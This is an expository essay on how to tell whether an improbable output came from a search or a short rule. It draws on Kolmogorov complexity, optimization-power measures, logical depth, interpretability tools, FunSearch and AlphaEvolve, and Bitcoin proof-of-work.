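# Telling whether an improbable output came from search or from a short rule

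## What counts as search, what counts as a short rule, and why the output can mislead

An output that looks too special to be an accident could have come about in at least two ways. It may be the result of a search, in which some process compared many candidates by a criterion and kept the one that scored best. Or it may come from a short rule, a brief procedure that produces the output directly, without comparing anything. Cryptographers try to tell these apart when they ask whether a designer hand-picked the constants in a cipher, and biologists do when they ask whether selection produced a molecule. Machine-learning researchers do the same when they ask whether a neural network that plays a game well is planning its moves or reacting to patterns on the board.

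A fair coin has the same probability, 2^-100 or about 10^-30, of producing each of these three strings of 100 binary digits: a hundred ones; the opening of pi in binary, which starts 11001001000011111101; and a record of 100 tosses of a fair coin. Improbability alone therefore needs no explanation, since any 100 tosses produce an equally improbable string. Yet nobody would believe that the coin produced the hundred ones, or the digits of pi once they had recognised them. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, trace this observation to Laplace, who made it in about 1800 but could not quantify it. Neither the ones nor the digits of pi needed a search, because a loop prints the ones and a standard formula generates pi, and neither procedure weighs alternatives.

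### Putting a number on simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, work out its size for both patterned strings and coin tosses. For n ones, or the first n digits of pi, K grows only as fast as the logarithm of n, because only the number n in the program changes. Most records of coin tosses have no short program, because there are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits. Less than a fraction 2^-k of all n-bit strings have a program shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one coin record in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the record itself.

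Algorithmic probability turns these lengths into probabilities. Imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it coin tosses in place of a program. The algorithmic probability of x is the chance that the computer prints x and halts:

m(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p that print x

Here |p| is the length of p in bits. Short programs contribute most of the sum, and Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that −log2 m(x) equals K(x) to within an additive constant. Coin tosses run as a program produce a long run of ones far more often than coin tosses written down as digits, which almost never do. Ray Solomonoff, who developed the idea in the 1960s, wanted a starting point for inference that gave every hypothesis some weight before the data arrived, with more weight for simpler ones.

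Both quantities depend on the programming language. Changing the language shifts K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages, which hardly matters for a very long string but matters a good deal for 100 digits. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, quote Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable languages would disagree by hundreds of bits, which is tolerable for the text of *War and Peace* but too much for a single line of digits. The three strings are therefore an illustration, and the argument becomes firm only for similar strings of a million digits. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) points out that one can always invent a language in which a given string has a short program, or one in which a row of zeros is more complex than anything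 else, so an investigator has to choose the language before looking at the string.

No program can compute K(x) for every string x. A program can approach K(x) from above by running all the short programs side by side and noting whenever one of them prints x. But some shorter programs will still be running, and Turing's halting theorem, proved in the *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), rules out a general method for telling which of them will ever stop. Bauwens and colleagues note that no program can compute K even to within a constant, and that any lower bound a program can compute stays under some fixed ceiling. Anyone can therefore show that a string has a short rule by writing the rule down, but beyond a certain size no general method can certify that a string has none. A file compressor such as gzip gives a usable upper bound, but it would not compress the binary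 digits of pi, even though a short program can print them.

### What a search is

The debate about search in machine learning starts from a definition in a 2019 paper by Hubinger et al. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". By this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal algorithm, and its behaviour does not settle the question. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but the designer did the search for a good shape. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe does not prove that the player is searching either, because a few simple rules are enough to produce it.

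*Selection vs Control*, a 2019 essay written in response, argues that this definition covers only half of what people mean by optimization. Selection tries many options, scores each and returns one. A controller has only one path through the world and must steer as it goes. A thermostat is a controller, and so is a plant, which achieves complicated ends without storing a goal anywhere. A guided missile may model where its target is heading and still compute its course from a formula. A chess program does both, since it picks each move by search but can't take a move back once it is played. The essay acknowledges that the boundary is blurry. For example, a gambler trying one slot machine after another samples options, as a search does, but bears the consequences of every try, as a controller does.

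Controllers are hard to classify from the outside because they adapt and reach their goals from many starting points without comparing candidates. Skilled habit can also look like search. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a research training programme, gives the example of a chess grandmaster with one second per move. The grandmaster relies mostly on heuristics (rules of thumb) shaped by years of deliberate calculation, and the move approximates a search that nobody is carrying out. The essay predicted that neural networks would also be a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like parts, and it treated search as a matter of degree.

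NicholasKees and janus (2022) write in *Searching for Search* that "we don't even know what 'search' is". People planning a long journey rarely list whole itineraries and score them. They work on constraints (there must be a flight, so there must be a trip to the airport), or they think in compressed concepts, as chess masters do when they treat a cluster of pawns as one unit. Such a search might never hold a complete candidate in a form an outsider would recognise. This seems right to me as a warning about negative results, because failing to find a list of candidates inside a system does not show that the system compared nothing.

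Both essays also doubted that transformers, the networks behind current language models, could run a proper search in one pass, because a fixed stack of layers allows only a fixed number of steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) weakens that doubt by proving that training on suitably chosen worked examples can teach a transformer depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end, backs up and tries the next. With k layers the network looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, so five layers give five steps and ten layers give 129. The theorem doesn't show whether a particular language model contains such a search, which has to be tested empirically.

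### Comparing chance, rule and search

Bayes' rule supplies a common scale for the rival explanations. The credibility of a hypothesis h, after someone has seen x, is proportional to the probability that h gives to x multiplied by the weight h had beforehand. With Solomonoff's weighting, a hypothesis that takes L(h) bits to describe starts with weight 2^-L(h). Taking logarithms turns the product into a bill in bits, and the lowest bill wins:

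cost(h) = L(h) − log2 P(x | h)

Explanations can be compared by the total bits needed to describe the explanation and then the output x given that explanation. A total that is d bits shorter means odds of 2^d to one in that explanation's favor. Chance takes few bits to describe, but any particular string of 100 binary digits then takes the full 100 bits. A short rule produces x with certainty, so only the rule has to be described. Search takes bits to describe the procedure and the criterion, plus bits to resolve any remaining uncertainty about which good candidate it would return.

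Suppose a 100-bit string passes a test that only one string in 2^20 passes, about one in a million. A process that draws strings at random until one passes gives this string probability 2^-80, where chance gives it 2^-100. The search hypothesis gains 20 bits (its optimization bits, the usual measure of how small a target an outcome hits), so it beats chance only if the procedure and the test together take less than 20 bits more to describe than the coin does. The test's length has to count because otherwise search could explain any string with the test "equal to this exact string". That test takes about 100 bits to write down, which cancels everything it gains. For the hundred ones, a search for the string with the most ones would also succeed with certainty, but it loses to the plain loop because its description has to include a way to generate strings and compare them.

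Nobody can compute the length of the shortest description exactly, so in practice people compare the shortest descriptions they have found. Starting weights can also defensibly be based on something other than description length. For example, someone who knows that a designer routinely tests thousands of candidates has good reason to give search a higher starting weight.

### A search program is also a short program

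Suppose a program goes through every string of a million digits in order, scores each with a simple formula and prints the one with the best score. The program needs only a loop, a formula and a comparison, perhaps a few hundred bits in all. It uses no randomness, so it always prints the same string, and that string's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is at most the length of the program. The loop would run for far longer than the age of the universe, but K does not measure running time. An observer therefore cannot tell from low complexity whether the string came from a search or from a rule that made no comparisons.

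*Institutional AI* (2026) makes the related argument that a learned optimizer in a trained network can have very low Kolmogorov complexity while its behaviour is arbitrarily complex. But deterministic behaviour cannot be more complex than the program plus its inputs, so any complexity beyond the program's own is either only apparent or comes from the surroundings. By contrast, the string that random search finds to pass the one-in-a-million test typically has a complexity only about 20 bits below its length, so high complexity is not evidence against search.

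Selecting for short programs can even favour search. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a training process that selects for short programs and only presents one long, complicated maze. Storing every turn takes many bits, while a general method for finding paths takes few, so the process may produce a program that can solve any maze. NicholasKees and janus make the same comparison between a book of chess openings and a much shorter program that works the openings out but takes longer to run. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on length to encourage search and a penalty on running time to discourage it.

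Running time may thus help distinguish search from a short rule. Logical depth, roughly the time a nearly shortest program needs to produce a string, is an attempt to infer that running time from the output. Another test is how the system responds to change. If a corridor in the maze is blocked, a path-finder takes a new route, while a system following a stored list of turns runs into the wall. A good controller may also get around the obstacle, however, so adaptation rules out some explanations but does not establish search. The most direct evidence would be a comparison of candidates inside the system.

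### Stored answers

Another possibility is that someone searched earlier and wrote the answers down, so the output comes from neither a live search nor a short rule. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a thought experiment about a machine that works this way. Programmers list every conversation that a person could type in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It handles each later sentence the same way. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them. The machine goes through the list only to find matches and never ranks one reply above another, so it does not search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

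Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Hanoch Ben-Yami disputed this in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself reveals its lack of intelligence. Whichever of them is right, behaviour alone cannot establish that a system searched, because a complete table can match a searcher's answer in every situation it covers, including situations an experimenter has altered. Description length does not distinguish the table from a searcher either. If a short deterministic program filled in the table, rerunning that program would regenerate it, so the table has low complexity even though the device that holds it does no searching.

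The number of possible cases is a better clue. Block considered the objection that an hour's conversation might run to 100 sentences with 10^15 meaningful choices for each, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that his argument needed only a logically possible machine. A real device has limited memory, so success across a great many unfamiliar cases is strong evidence against pure storage. It is weaker evidence against heuristics, which can cover cases that nobody listed.

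Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when training will store the results of search and when it will produce a searcher. Training has P bits of optimization to spend on N situations, each of which needs its own policy. Building a system that applies x bits of search for itself costs f(x), and training spreads the rest over the N situations, so each one receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

Let P be 1,000 and let each bit of built-in search use up 50 of it. With fewer than 50 situations, the best choice is to have no built-in search and let training tune every response directly. With more than 50, the best choice is to put everything into search. The model is crude, as its inventors concede, but it explains why a varied environment makes stored answers a less likely explanation.

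### Reading and changing a network's internals

Researchers who can inspect the inside of a neural network rely mainly on two tools. One is the probe, a small model trained to read some quantity from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. NicholasKees and janus warn that a probe for "king safety" in a chess network might be picking up the number of pieces on the board. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that earlier probes of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban gave weight to channels that were only spuriously correlated with its plans.

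Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing how the output changes. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Colosseum is in" while one of its activations comes from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried the information that changed the answer. A successful patch shows that the output depends on an activation, but not whether the activation encodes one candidate among several or the only plan the network formed.

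## Counting bits of optimization, and what the count misses

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and decision-making, proposed a way to measure how strongly a process steers the world. *Measuring Optimization Power* starts from two ingredients. One is a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best. The other is a baseline distribution, the probabilities those outcomes would have if nothing were steering. Add up the baseline probabilities of every outcome at least as good as the one that happened, then take minus the base-2 logarithm:

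OP(x) = −log2 (the sum of p(y) over all outcomes y ranked at least as high as x)

The result is in bits, and each extra bit means a target half as probable. Someone who gets the second best of eight equally likely outcomes has hit a target of probability 2/8, which is worth 2 bits. A discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 essay by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room had one chance in 2,048 of being tidy without the robot, a tidy room scores 11 bits.

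The number of bits is worthless if the ranking can be chosen freely, because any outcome comes top of a ranking made to fit it. Yudkowsky raised this problem when he asked how anyone could know that a random-looking string of 30 tosses was not exactly what some mind wanted.

### When the bits count in favour of an optimizer

His answer is that a statement of what a mind wants and how capable it is must shorten the description of events by more than the statement's own length. Some of the evidence is used up in establishing that there is an optimizer, working out its goal and estimating its power, and only the predictive accuracy left over counts as a gain. A goal invented to fit one record of 30 tosses provides no gain, just as the test "equal to this exact string" provides none.

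Yudkowsky also required that there be no better description that leaves out optimization. If a coin always lands heads, nobody needs to add that it wants to. The hundred ones don't count as optimization for the same reason, since a simple loop prints them. He thought it was useful to describe a system by its goals when an observer can predict where it will end up but not the steps it will take, even after someone disturbs it. Whether a system meets the condition therefore depends on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as moving parts without ever mentioning what the person wanted.

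In the comments under the essay, one commenter felt that an optimizer that climbs a single hill is weaker than one that finds the highest peak in a whole range, although both score the same if their targets are equally small. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question of effort, which depends on the searcher. One mind may solve a problem with a short program, "like water running downhill", while another may fail to solve it. He argued that if a known deterministic solution meant a result didn't count as optimization, then perfect play at checkers would take no optimization, since a program now plays the game provably correctly.

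The reply is reasonable about effort but hard to reconcile with the coin example. The checkers program also has a complete mechanical description, from which an observer with enough computing power could predict every move. Applied strictly, the rule by which the coin has no wishes would mean that the program has none either. The later definition from Hubinger and colleagues avoids this problem, because under it a program that compares moves is searching, however well its programmer can predict it. But applying their definition requires looking inside the program, while Yudkowsky's measure requires only the outcome.

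Another commenter compared two tasks. The first is to output ten million binary digits with no two neighbours different. Only all ones and all zeros qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. The second is to output ten million digits that play as a pleasant song. Many more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits. Yet a few lines of code solve the first task, and the second is much harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first looks easy only to someone who spots the pattern at once, and that it would be the harder task for someone guessing at random with a tester that answers yes or no. But he granted that for a single problem, stating the goal may not take a much shorter message than stating the output. For a row of ten million ones, "no two neighbours different" and "repeat one digit" are about equally short, so we can't use message length to choose between a goal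 and a rule as the explanation.

### The wrong probability, and the missing baseline

Another objection in the comments is that the formula uses the wrong probability for deciding whether an optimizer exists. It adds up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as good as the actual one, as a p-value does. Bayes' rule instead compares the probability of the actual outcome with and without an optimizer. Suppose any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome worth 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though a result at least that good occurs by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

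The objection is correct. OP(x) equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the searcher draws at random until something passes, as in the earlier example of the one-in-a-million test, but the two numbers differ for other searchers. An observer therefore has to specify how strong a search they expect, including how many candidates it could have tried.

The choice of baseline also causes problems. One commenter on MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's essay imagined ranking "the laws of physics continue unbroken" above a huge number of ways of breaking them. If every outcome on the list counts equally, each ordinary moment hits a tiny target and so scores many bits. Another commenter worried that the bits would vanish as the observer learned more about the robot, because someone who knows it will tidy the room isn't surprised when it does. The reply was that the bits come from comparing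 the actual world with a world without the robot, and that an experimenter could measure the difference by setting up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without. This works for robots but helps much less with a single string of digits, because nobody can rerun history without the suspected optimizer.

### Detecting optimization by compression

Alex Altair, who works on formal theories of optimization, addresses the problem of the unknown ranking in *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023). If any ranking is allowed, every system counts as strongly optimizing for whatever state it ends in. Altair compares this with a coin that lands heads 20 times in a row. A fair coin does that about once in a million tries, as often as it produces any other sequence of 20 flips, but people conclude from the heads that the coin is not fair because they already have another explanation available.

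Suppose one coin in a thousand always lands heads. Such a coin is certain to produce 20 heads in a row, so after seeing them, the odds are about 1,050 to one that the coin is of this kind. A coin built to produce one particular jumbled sequence would fit that sequence just as well, but there are about a million possible sequences of 20 flips, so the prior probability of any one such coin is too small for the perfect fit to make it likely.

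Altair replaces the list of trick coins with the set of all programs, weighted by length as in Solomonoff's scheme. If a system ends in a state with low Kolmogorov complexity, some short program explains that state far better than chance does. Altair also gives a reason to expect such states from optimizers. An optimizer is part of the system it acts on, so any criterion stored inside it must be much shorter than a full description of the system's state.

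This works as a test against chance, since few random strings are compressible, but it does not separate search from a short rule. The binary digits of pi, Altair's example of a pattern that intuition might miss, pass easily, and so does a crystal. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair observed that an ice cube has lower Kolmogorov complexity than the same amount of liquid water, and suggested that a system is being objectively optimized when its complexity falls. But water freezes without any search through possible lattices for the best one.

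Altair would not regard the ice as a counterexample. Altair uses "optimization" for any movement of a system's state up a ranking, which includes a ball rolling into a hollow, and reserves "agent" for something that can weigh uncertain outcomes. This usage is coherent, but it doesn't show whether anything compared alternatives, because the ice, the digits of pi and a state that a planner chose out of thousands all give the same reading. Altair's draft mentions two other checks that need more than the final state: whether the process still maximizes the same thing in other environments, and whether it has a criterion encoded inside it.

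### What a better measure would have to satisfy

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel hoped to improve on Yudkowsky's count by using a utility function, which records how much better one outcome is than another as well as which is better. In a follow-up later in 2023 they set out conditions for a score that depends on the baseline p, the distribution of outcomes p_a after an action a, and the utility function u:

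- Small changes in p, p_a or u change the score only slightly (continuity).
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
- So does adding the same number to every utility.
- An action that leaves expected utility where the baseline had it scores zero.
- Of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility scores higher (strict monotonicity).
- Choosing between two actions with a weighted coin earns the weighted average of their scores (convex-linearity).

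A seventh, informal condition was that the measure be "interesting and not weird". Yudkowsky's count fails three of the other six. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that always leads to the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores log2(3/2), or 0.58 bits. An action that leads to the worst or the best outcome with equal probability has a lower expected utility, 2, but a higher average score, 0.79 bits.

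The impossibility result is that a score meets all six conditions only if it is expected utility in other units. With E for expected value, and two fixed outcomes x1 and x2 to set the unit, one such score is

(E[u] under p_a − E[u] under p) / (u(x1) − u(x2))

This is just the gain in expected utility, so it fails the seventh condition. The six conditions do not contradict one another, and a cleverer choice of unit might still give something new. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel therefore called the result moderately strong evidence that no interesting measure of this kind exists, which seems about right.

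Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up convex-linearity. Garrabrant's score is the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would achieve an expected utility at least as high as the action did:

score(a) = the minimum of D(p ‖ p′) over all p′ with expected utility at least that of p_a

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. An action that changes the world drastically for a small gain gets credit only for the small gain, and a mirror-image rule gives harmful actions negative scores. The proposal meets the other five formal conditions. However, the score belongs to a whole distribution and is no longer an average of scores for single outcomes, so someone who has seen one output would first have to guess the distribution it came from.

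Going back to a bare ranking does not help either. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, written after a 2024 research camp, compares an agent that is equally likely to reach the best state or the third best with one that mixes the second best and the fourth. In general, a ranking does not determine which is the better optimizer. Converting ranks into bits settles the comparison, but the bits then act as a reward, and the best optimizer is the agent with the highest expected reward.

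The choice among these measures hardly matters, though, for telling search from a short rule. Each measure scores the result against a given criterion and baseline, so a rule that produces the same outcomes as a search gets the same score.

### Why searches often return simple answers

If search usually produced complicated outputs, low complexity would at least be evidence against it. Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, show that for a large class of problems the opposite holds. Their argument extends the case of the short program that scores every string of a million digits and prints the best. For any finite set X of candidates and any computable scoring function f, a program can sort the candidates from best to worst and print the one at rank r, and its length limits the complexity of the answer:

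K(x_r | n) ≤ K(X | n) + K(f | n) + K(r | n) + a constant

The bar means that the program is given n, so describing n doesn't add to the program's length. The best candidate has rank 1, which takes almost no bits to state. If the set and the scoring function also have short descriptions, so does the winner, however long the sorting would take. A simple set can have complex members. Dingle and Hutter mention Borges's imaginary library of all possible 410-page books. A trivial program generates the whole library, but specifying a typical book would take hundreds of pages.

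The bound also connects Yudkowsky's count with Altair's test. Among 2^n equally likely strings, the one at rank r has n − log2 r bits of optimization, and stating r takes roughly log2 r bits. A string with b bits of optimization therefore has a description of about n − b bits plus the length of the scoring rule. So a string strongly optimized under a short scoring rule is always compressible. Altair planned a section on this point but left it unwritten in the draft.

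The highest-scoring string need not look simple. If the scoring function rewards closeness to the digits of pi, the best string is the digits of pi, which most people would take for noise. The lowest-scoring string is as simple as the highest, because it can be specified by its rank in the ordering, which is the size of the set. When the score is the number of ones, for example, the worst string is all zeros. Low complexity may mark an extreme of some ranking, but it does not show whether anyone was aiming for the top or the bottom.

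The count does not reveal the ranking either. Dingle (2022), in *Optima and Simplicity in Nature*, points out that two random scoring functions on a set X have the same winner with probability 1/|X|, which is usually tiny, but that two simple functions agree far more often because both their winners come from the small set of simple objects. For example, a string of a hundred ones wins among strings of that length for the most ones, the longest unbroken run and the largest binary number. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves a related result about behaviour. For any account of an agent as a planner pursuing a reward, another account of similar complexity fits the same behaviour with the opposite reward.

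### FunSearch: a search that found a short program

The cap set problem is a real example of a long search with a compact answer. Take all lists of n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, and find the largest collection in which no three lists add up to zero in every entry, counting 3 as 0. If each list is treated as a point, this means that no three points in the collection lie on a line. For n = 2, the largest collection has four points. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to n = 6. At n = 8 there are 6,561 points, and *X-evolve* (2025) puts the number of ways to choose 512 of them at about 10^779.

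Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, tackled the problem with a system called FunSearch. They wrote a fixed program that starts with an empty collection and keeps adding the highest-priority point that does not complete a forbidden triple. FunSearch evolves only the function that assigns the priorities, beginning with one that treats all points alike. It shows a language model two earlier versions of the function, ordered by score, and the model writes a third. An evaluator runs the program with the new function and scores the function by the size of the resulting cap set.

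FunSearch stores the working functions in several separate populations and builds each new prompt mostly from high-scoring ones. Every four hours it discards the worse half of the populations and restarts them with good functions from the others. Producing the results took on the order of a million samples from the language model. In eight dimensions, only four of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 points, which was larger than any known before.

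FunSearch clearly found its winning function by search. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) classes the method as a form of enumeration, since the language model did not produce a winning function straight away and the system had to generate candidates and test them. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that one of FunSearch's related constructions took two million programs and $800 to $1,400 of computing.

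Romera-Paredes and colleagues searched over programs because they expected good solutions to have structure, and a structured solution can be written far more briefly as a program than as a list. Their clearest example is an admissible set, a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. It contains 237,984 lists of 24 entries. Writing them all out takes about nine million bits, but a few lines of code generate them. FunSearch also favours shorter programs when it picks which ones to build on. Its inventors say it looks, in a loose sense, for solutions with low Kolmogorov complexity.

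People can also read a program. The team noticed that the function that produced a smaller admissible set handled its twelve coordinates in four groups of three, and that the set stayed the same when the coordinates rotated within a group. They then searched only among sets with this kind of symmetry, which let them find much larger ones. This increased the lower bound on the cap set capacity, roughly the factor by which the largest cap set grows with each added dimension, from 2.2180 to 2.2202. *X-evolve* has since raised it to 2.2203, still far from the upper bound of 2.756.

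Someone who sees only the 512 points and works out a short program for them would reasonably conclude that the set came from a short rule. A short rule does generate the set, but the set was found by searching through candidate functions. The finished program ranks points by priority but never compares one cap set with another, and its output doesn't show how many functions were rejected.

*Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) warns that language models trained after the FunSearch paper appeared may have seen the record-breaking program. If the experiment is repeated, such a model might produce the same 512 points by recalling the result of the earlier search.

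### AlphaEvolve and its successors

FunSearch evolved one function of up to 20 lines. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples from a language model instead of millions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and improved on several.

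In AlphaEvolve's "search mode", the evolving programs are themselves search procedures. Each gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and may try millions of candidates. The resulting programs are hard to interpret, but mathematicians can still study the constructions these programs find. In "generalizer mode", AlphaEvolve has to write one program that works for every problem size. This is harder, but it led to a general construction for a version of the Kakeya problem over finite fields, which other AI systems then proved correct and formally verified.

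In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve looks for a short rule, while in search mode it accepts any object with a good score. Georgiev and colleagues report that it also does very well when the best solution has no simple description, even as a program, and heuristic search is the best way to find it. In such cases, the complexity of the output depends on the problem, and a complex output may take about as much searching as a simple one.

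Even with the winning program and its score, much of how the system found the program remains unknown. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected 121 runs of four systems of this type. A better score could come from a new algorithm, from retuning the constants of an old one, from recombining ideas the language model already had, or from overfitting to the scoring program. To tell these explanations apart, Pelleriti and colleagues needed the full record of each run, and they reran parts of it with constants changed or components removed. About 30% of the lines of code that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

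Records of the candidates compared during a search are becoming less complete. FunSearch stores its scored candidates in a database outside the language model, where they can be counted. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) also keeps such a population, but an agent based on a language model runs experiments to develop each candidate between formal evaluations. *AgentDiscover* (2026) lets an agent run the entire search and scores its results with a verifier. A log of formal scores therefore omits any other comparisons the agent made along the way.

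### When the best answer is complicated

Dingle and Hutter's bound is weak when the problem itself takes many bits to state. Suppose an office has to match 100 people to 100 jobs, and a table of 10,000 random numbers gives each person's suitability for each job. Describing the scoring function requires copying out the table. The best matching will typically have a complexity of about log2(100!), or 525 bits, the same as a random matching. A similar problem arises in model magnets, where random forces push neighbouring atoms to align or to oppose each other. The arrangement with the lowest energy is usually complex, and finding it is a classic optimization problem.

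Anyone who applied Altair's test to the matching alone would dismiss it as noise, even though it beats every alternative. So search can produce an output that lacks low complexity, and the digits of pi and the ice cube have already shown that low complexity is not enough to conclude that an output came from search.

An observer who also has the table can infer much more. Given the table, "the best matching" describes the answer completely in a few words, saving roughly 525 bits over chance. The criterion was also fixed before anyone saw the answer, so nobody can have tailored it to fit. This is strong evidence that something compared matchings by their suitability, though the person who handed over the answer may have copied it from someone else.

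## Logical depth and sophistication: signs of long computation in an output

Kolmogorov complexity does not measure running time, which is where an exhaustive search and a simple loop differ most. In the 1980s Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a way to estimate from a string how long it took to compute. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett treats the programs that print a string as rival explanations of where it came from. The shortest program is the most plausible explanation, so its running time is the most plausible length of the string's history. Bennett called this running time the string's logical depth. A fossil is deep in this sense because it is plausible only as a product of long evolution.

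Kolmogorov had already remarked in 1965 that short programs might take a "thoroughly unreal duration" to produce some simple objects (quoted in Bédard, 2020, *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*). He meant to study such objects but never published anything on them.

### Why near-shortest programs count

Suppose the shortest program for a string has 1,000 bits and runs for a century, while another has 1,001 bits and finishes in a second. Under Solomonoff's weighting the quick program is half as plausible as the slow one, so the string is poor evidence that anyone computed for a century. The definition therefore includes an allowance of c bits, called the significance parameter. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, use this version:

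depth_c(x) = the shortest running time of any program that prints x and has at most K(x) + c bits

The string in the example has a depth of a century with c = 0 and a depth of a second with c = 1. The evidence for a long history would be much better if every program that finished within a year needed at least 1,020 bits, because a quick origin would then require 20 bits of coincidence, about as likely as 20 coin tosses all landing tails. The choice of c can matter even more for other strings. Antunes, Souto and Vitanyi (2017) showed that for some strings, raising c by one reduces the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function of the string's length.

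Under Bennett's own definition, a string is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits. The two definitions give similar answers, and Bennett's makes it easier to see why depth obeys a slow growth law. Under this law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow string into a deep one, and a fast process that uses randomness can do so only with low probability.

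To see why, suppose a brief, quick procedure turns x into a deep string y. Any quick program for x, followed by this procedure, is a quick program for y. Because y is deep, the combined program contains at least s wasted bits. The procedure is too brief to hold many of them, so nearly all are in the program for x. Every quick program for x is wasteful, so x was already deep.

Bennett illustrates the law with a flask of sterile nutrient solution. If someone adds one bacterium, the flask soon fills with bacteria. Its depth hardly changes, because the first cell was already deep and the rest are copies. Without that first cell, no bacteria appear, although the second law of thermodynamics would permit them.

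### Zeros, coin tosses and the digits of pi

A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A record of a million coin tosses is also shallow, because a program that contains the whole record and copies it out is close to the shortest possible, and copying is fast. Depth is therefore low at both extremes of Kolmogorov complexity. It is also low for a string that alternates zeros with coin tosses, which lies between them.

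It is harder to tell whether the digits of pi are deep. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, suggests the second million digits as a possible deep string. They look random, and the obvious short program has to compute pi, discard the first million digits and print the next million. But nobody has ruled out a faster short program. Known methods also compute n digits in time that grows only slightly faster than n, so any depth the digits have is small compared with that of the output of an exhaustive search.

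Bennett described a short program that prints a provably deep string of any chosen length N, provided N is at least a few thousand bits. The program simulates every computation that takes fewer than 2^N steps, then prints the first N-bit string whose algorithmic probability from those computations alone is below 2^(-N/2). Such a string must exist because the probabilities of all 2^N strings add up to at most 1. Fast computations, even taken together, are extremely unlikely to produce it, although the program that prints it is short. This program is itself a search, since it tests strings in order until one passes. It would take time doubly exponential in N, so nobody will ever run it.

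### A number that took a trillion trials

Bitcoin, a digital currency, produces deep strings on a practical scale. To add a block of transactions, a computer must find a number, called a nonce, such that a hash of the block and the nonce begins with a set number of zero bits. A hash function scrambles its input into a fixed-length string that looks random, so the only known method is to keep trying numbers. *Nakamoto Consensus from Multiple Resources*, by Baig, Günther and Pietrzak, describes each block as a record of the work that went into it. Participants accept the chain of blocks with the most recorded work.

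Suppose the hash must begin with k = 40 zero bits. Each trial succeeds with probability 2^-40, so a success takes about 2^40 (roughly a trillion) trials. If the computer tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, the number that succeeds, called the nonce, is about 40 bits long. An observer who has the block can explain the nonce with either of two programs. The first stores the nonce and prints it, so it is about k bits long and runs in almost no time. The second tries numbers in order until the hash begins with k zeros. Apart from the few bits that state k, the second program's length doesn't depend on k, but it needs about 2^k trials.

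For a single block the printing program is shorter, because the search program has to contain the hash function and a loop. Bennett estimates that fixed overheads of this kind typically come to a few thousand bits. Suppose that the search program takes 4,000 bits. The same program can find the nonces for any number of blocks, while the printing program grows by 40 bits with each one. For 1,000 blocks the options are roughly these:

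| Program, given the 1,000 blocks | Length in bits | Hash trials |
|---|---|---|
| Print every nonce | 40,000 | none |
| Print the first 20 bits of each nonce and search for the rest | 24,000 | a billion |
| Search for every nonce from the start | 4,000 | 10^15 |

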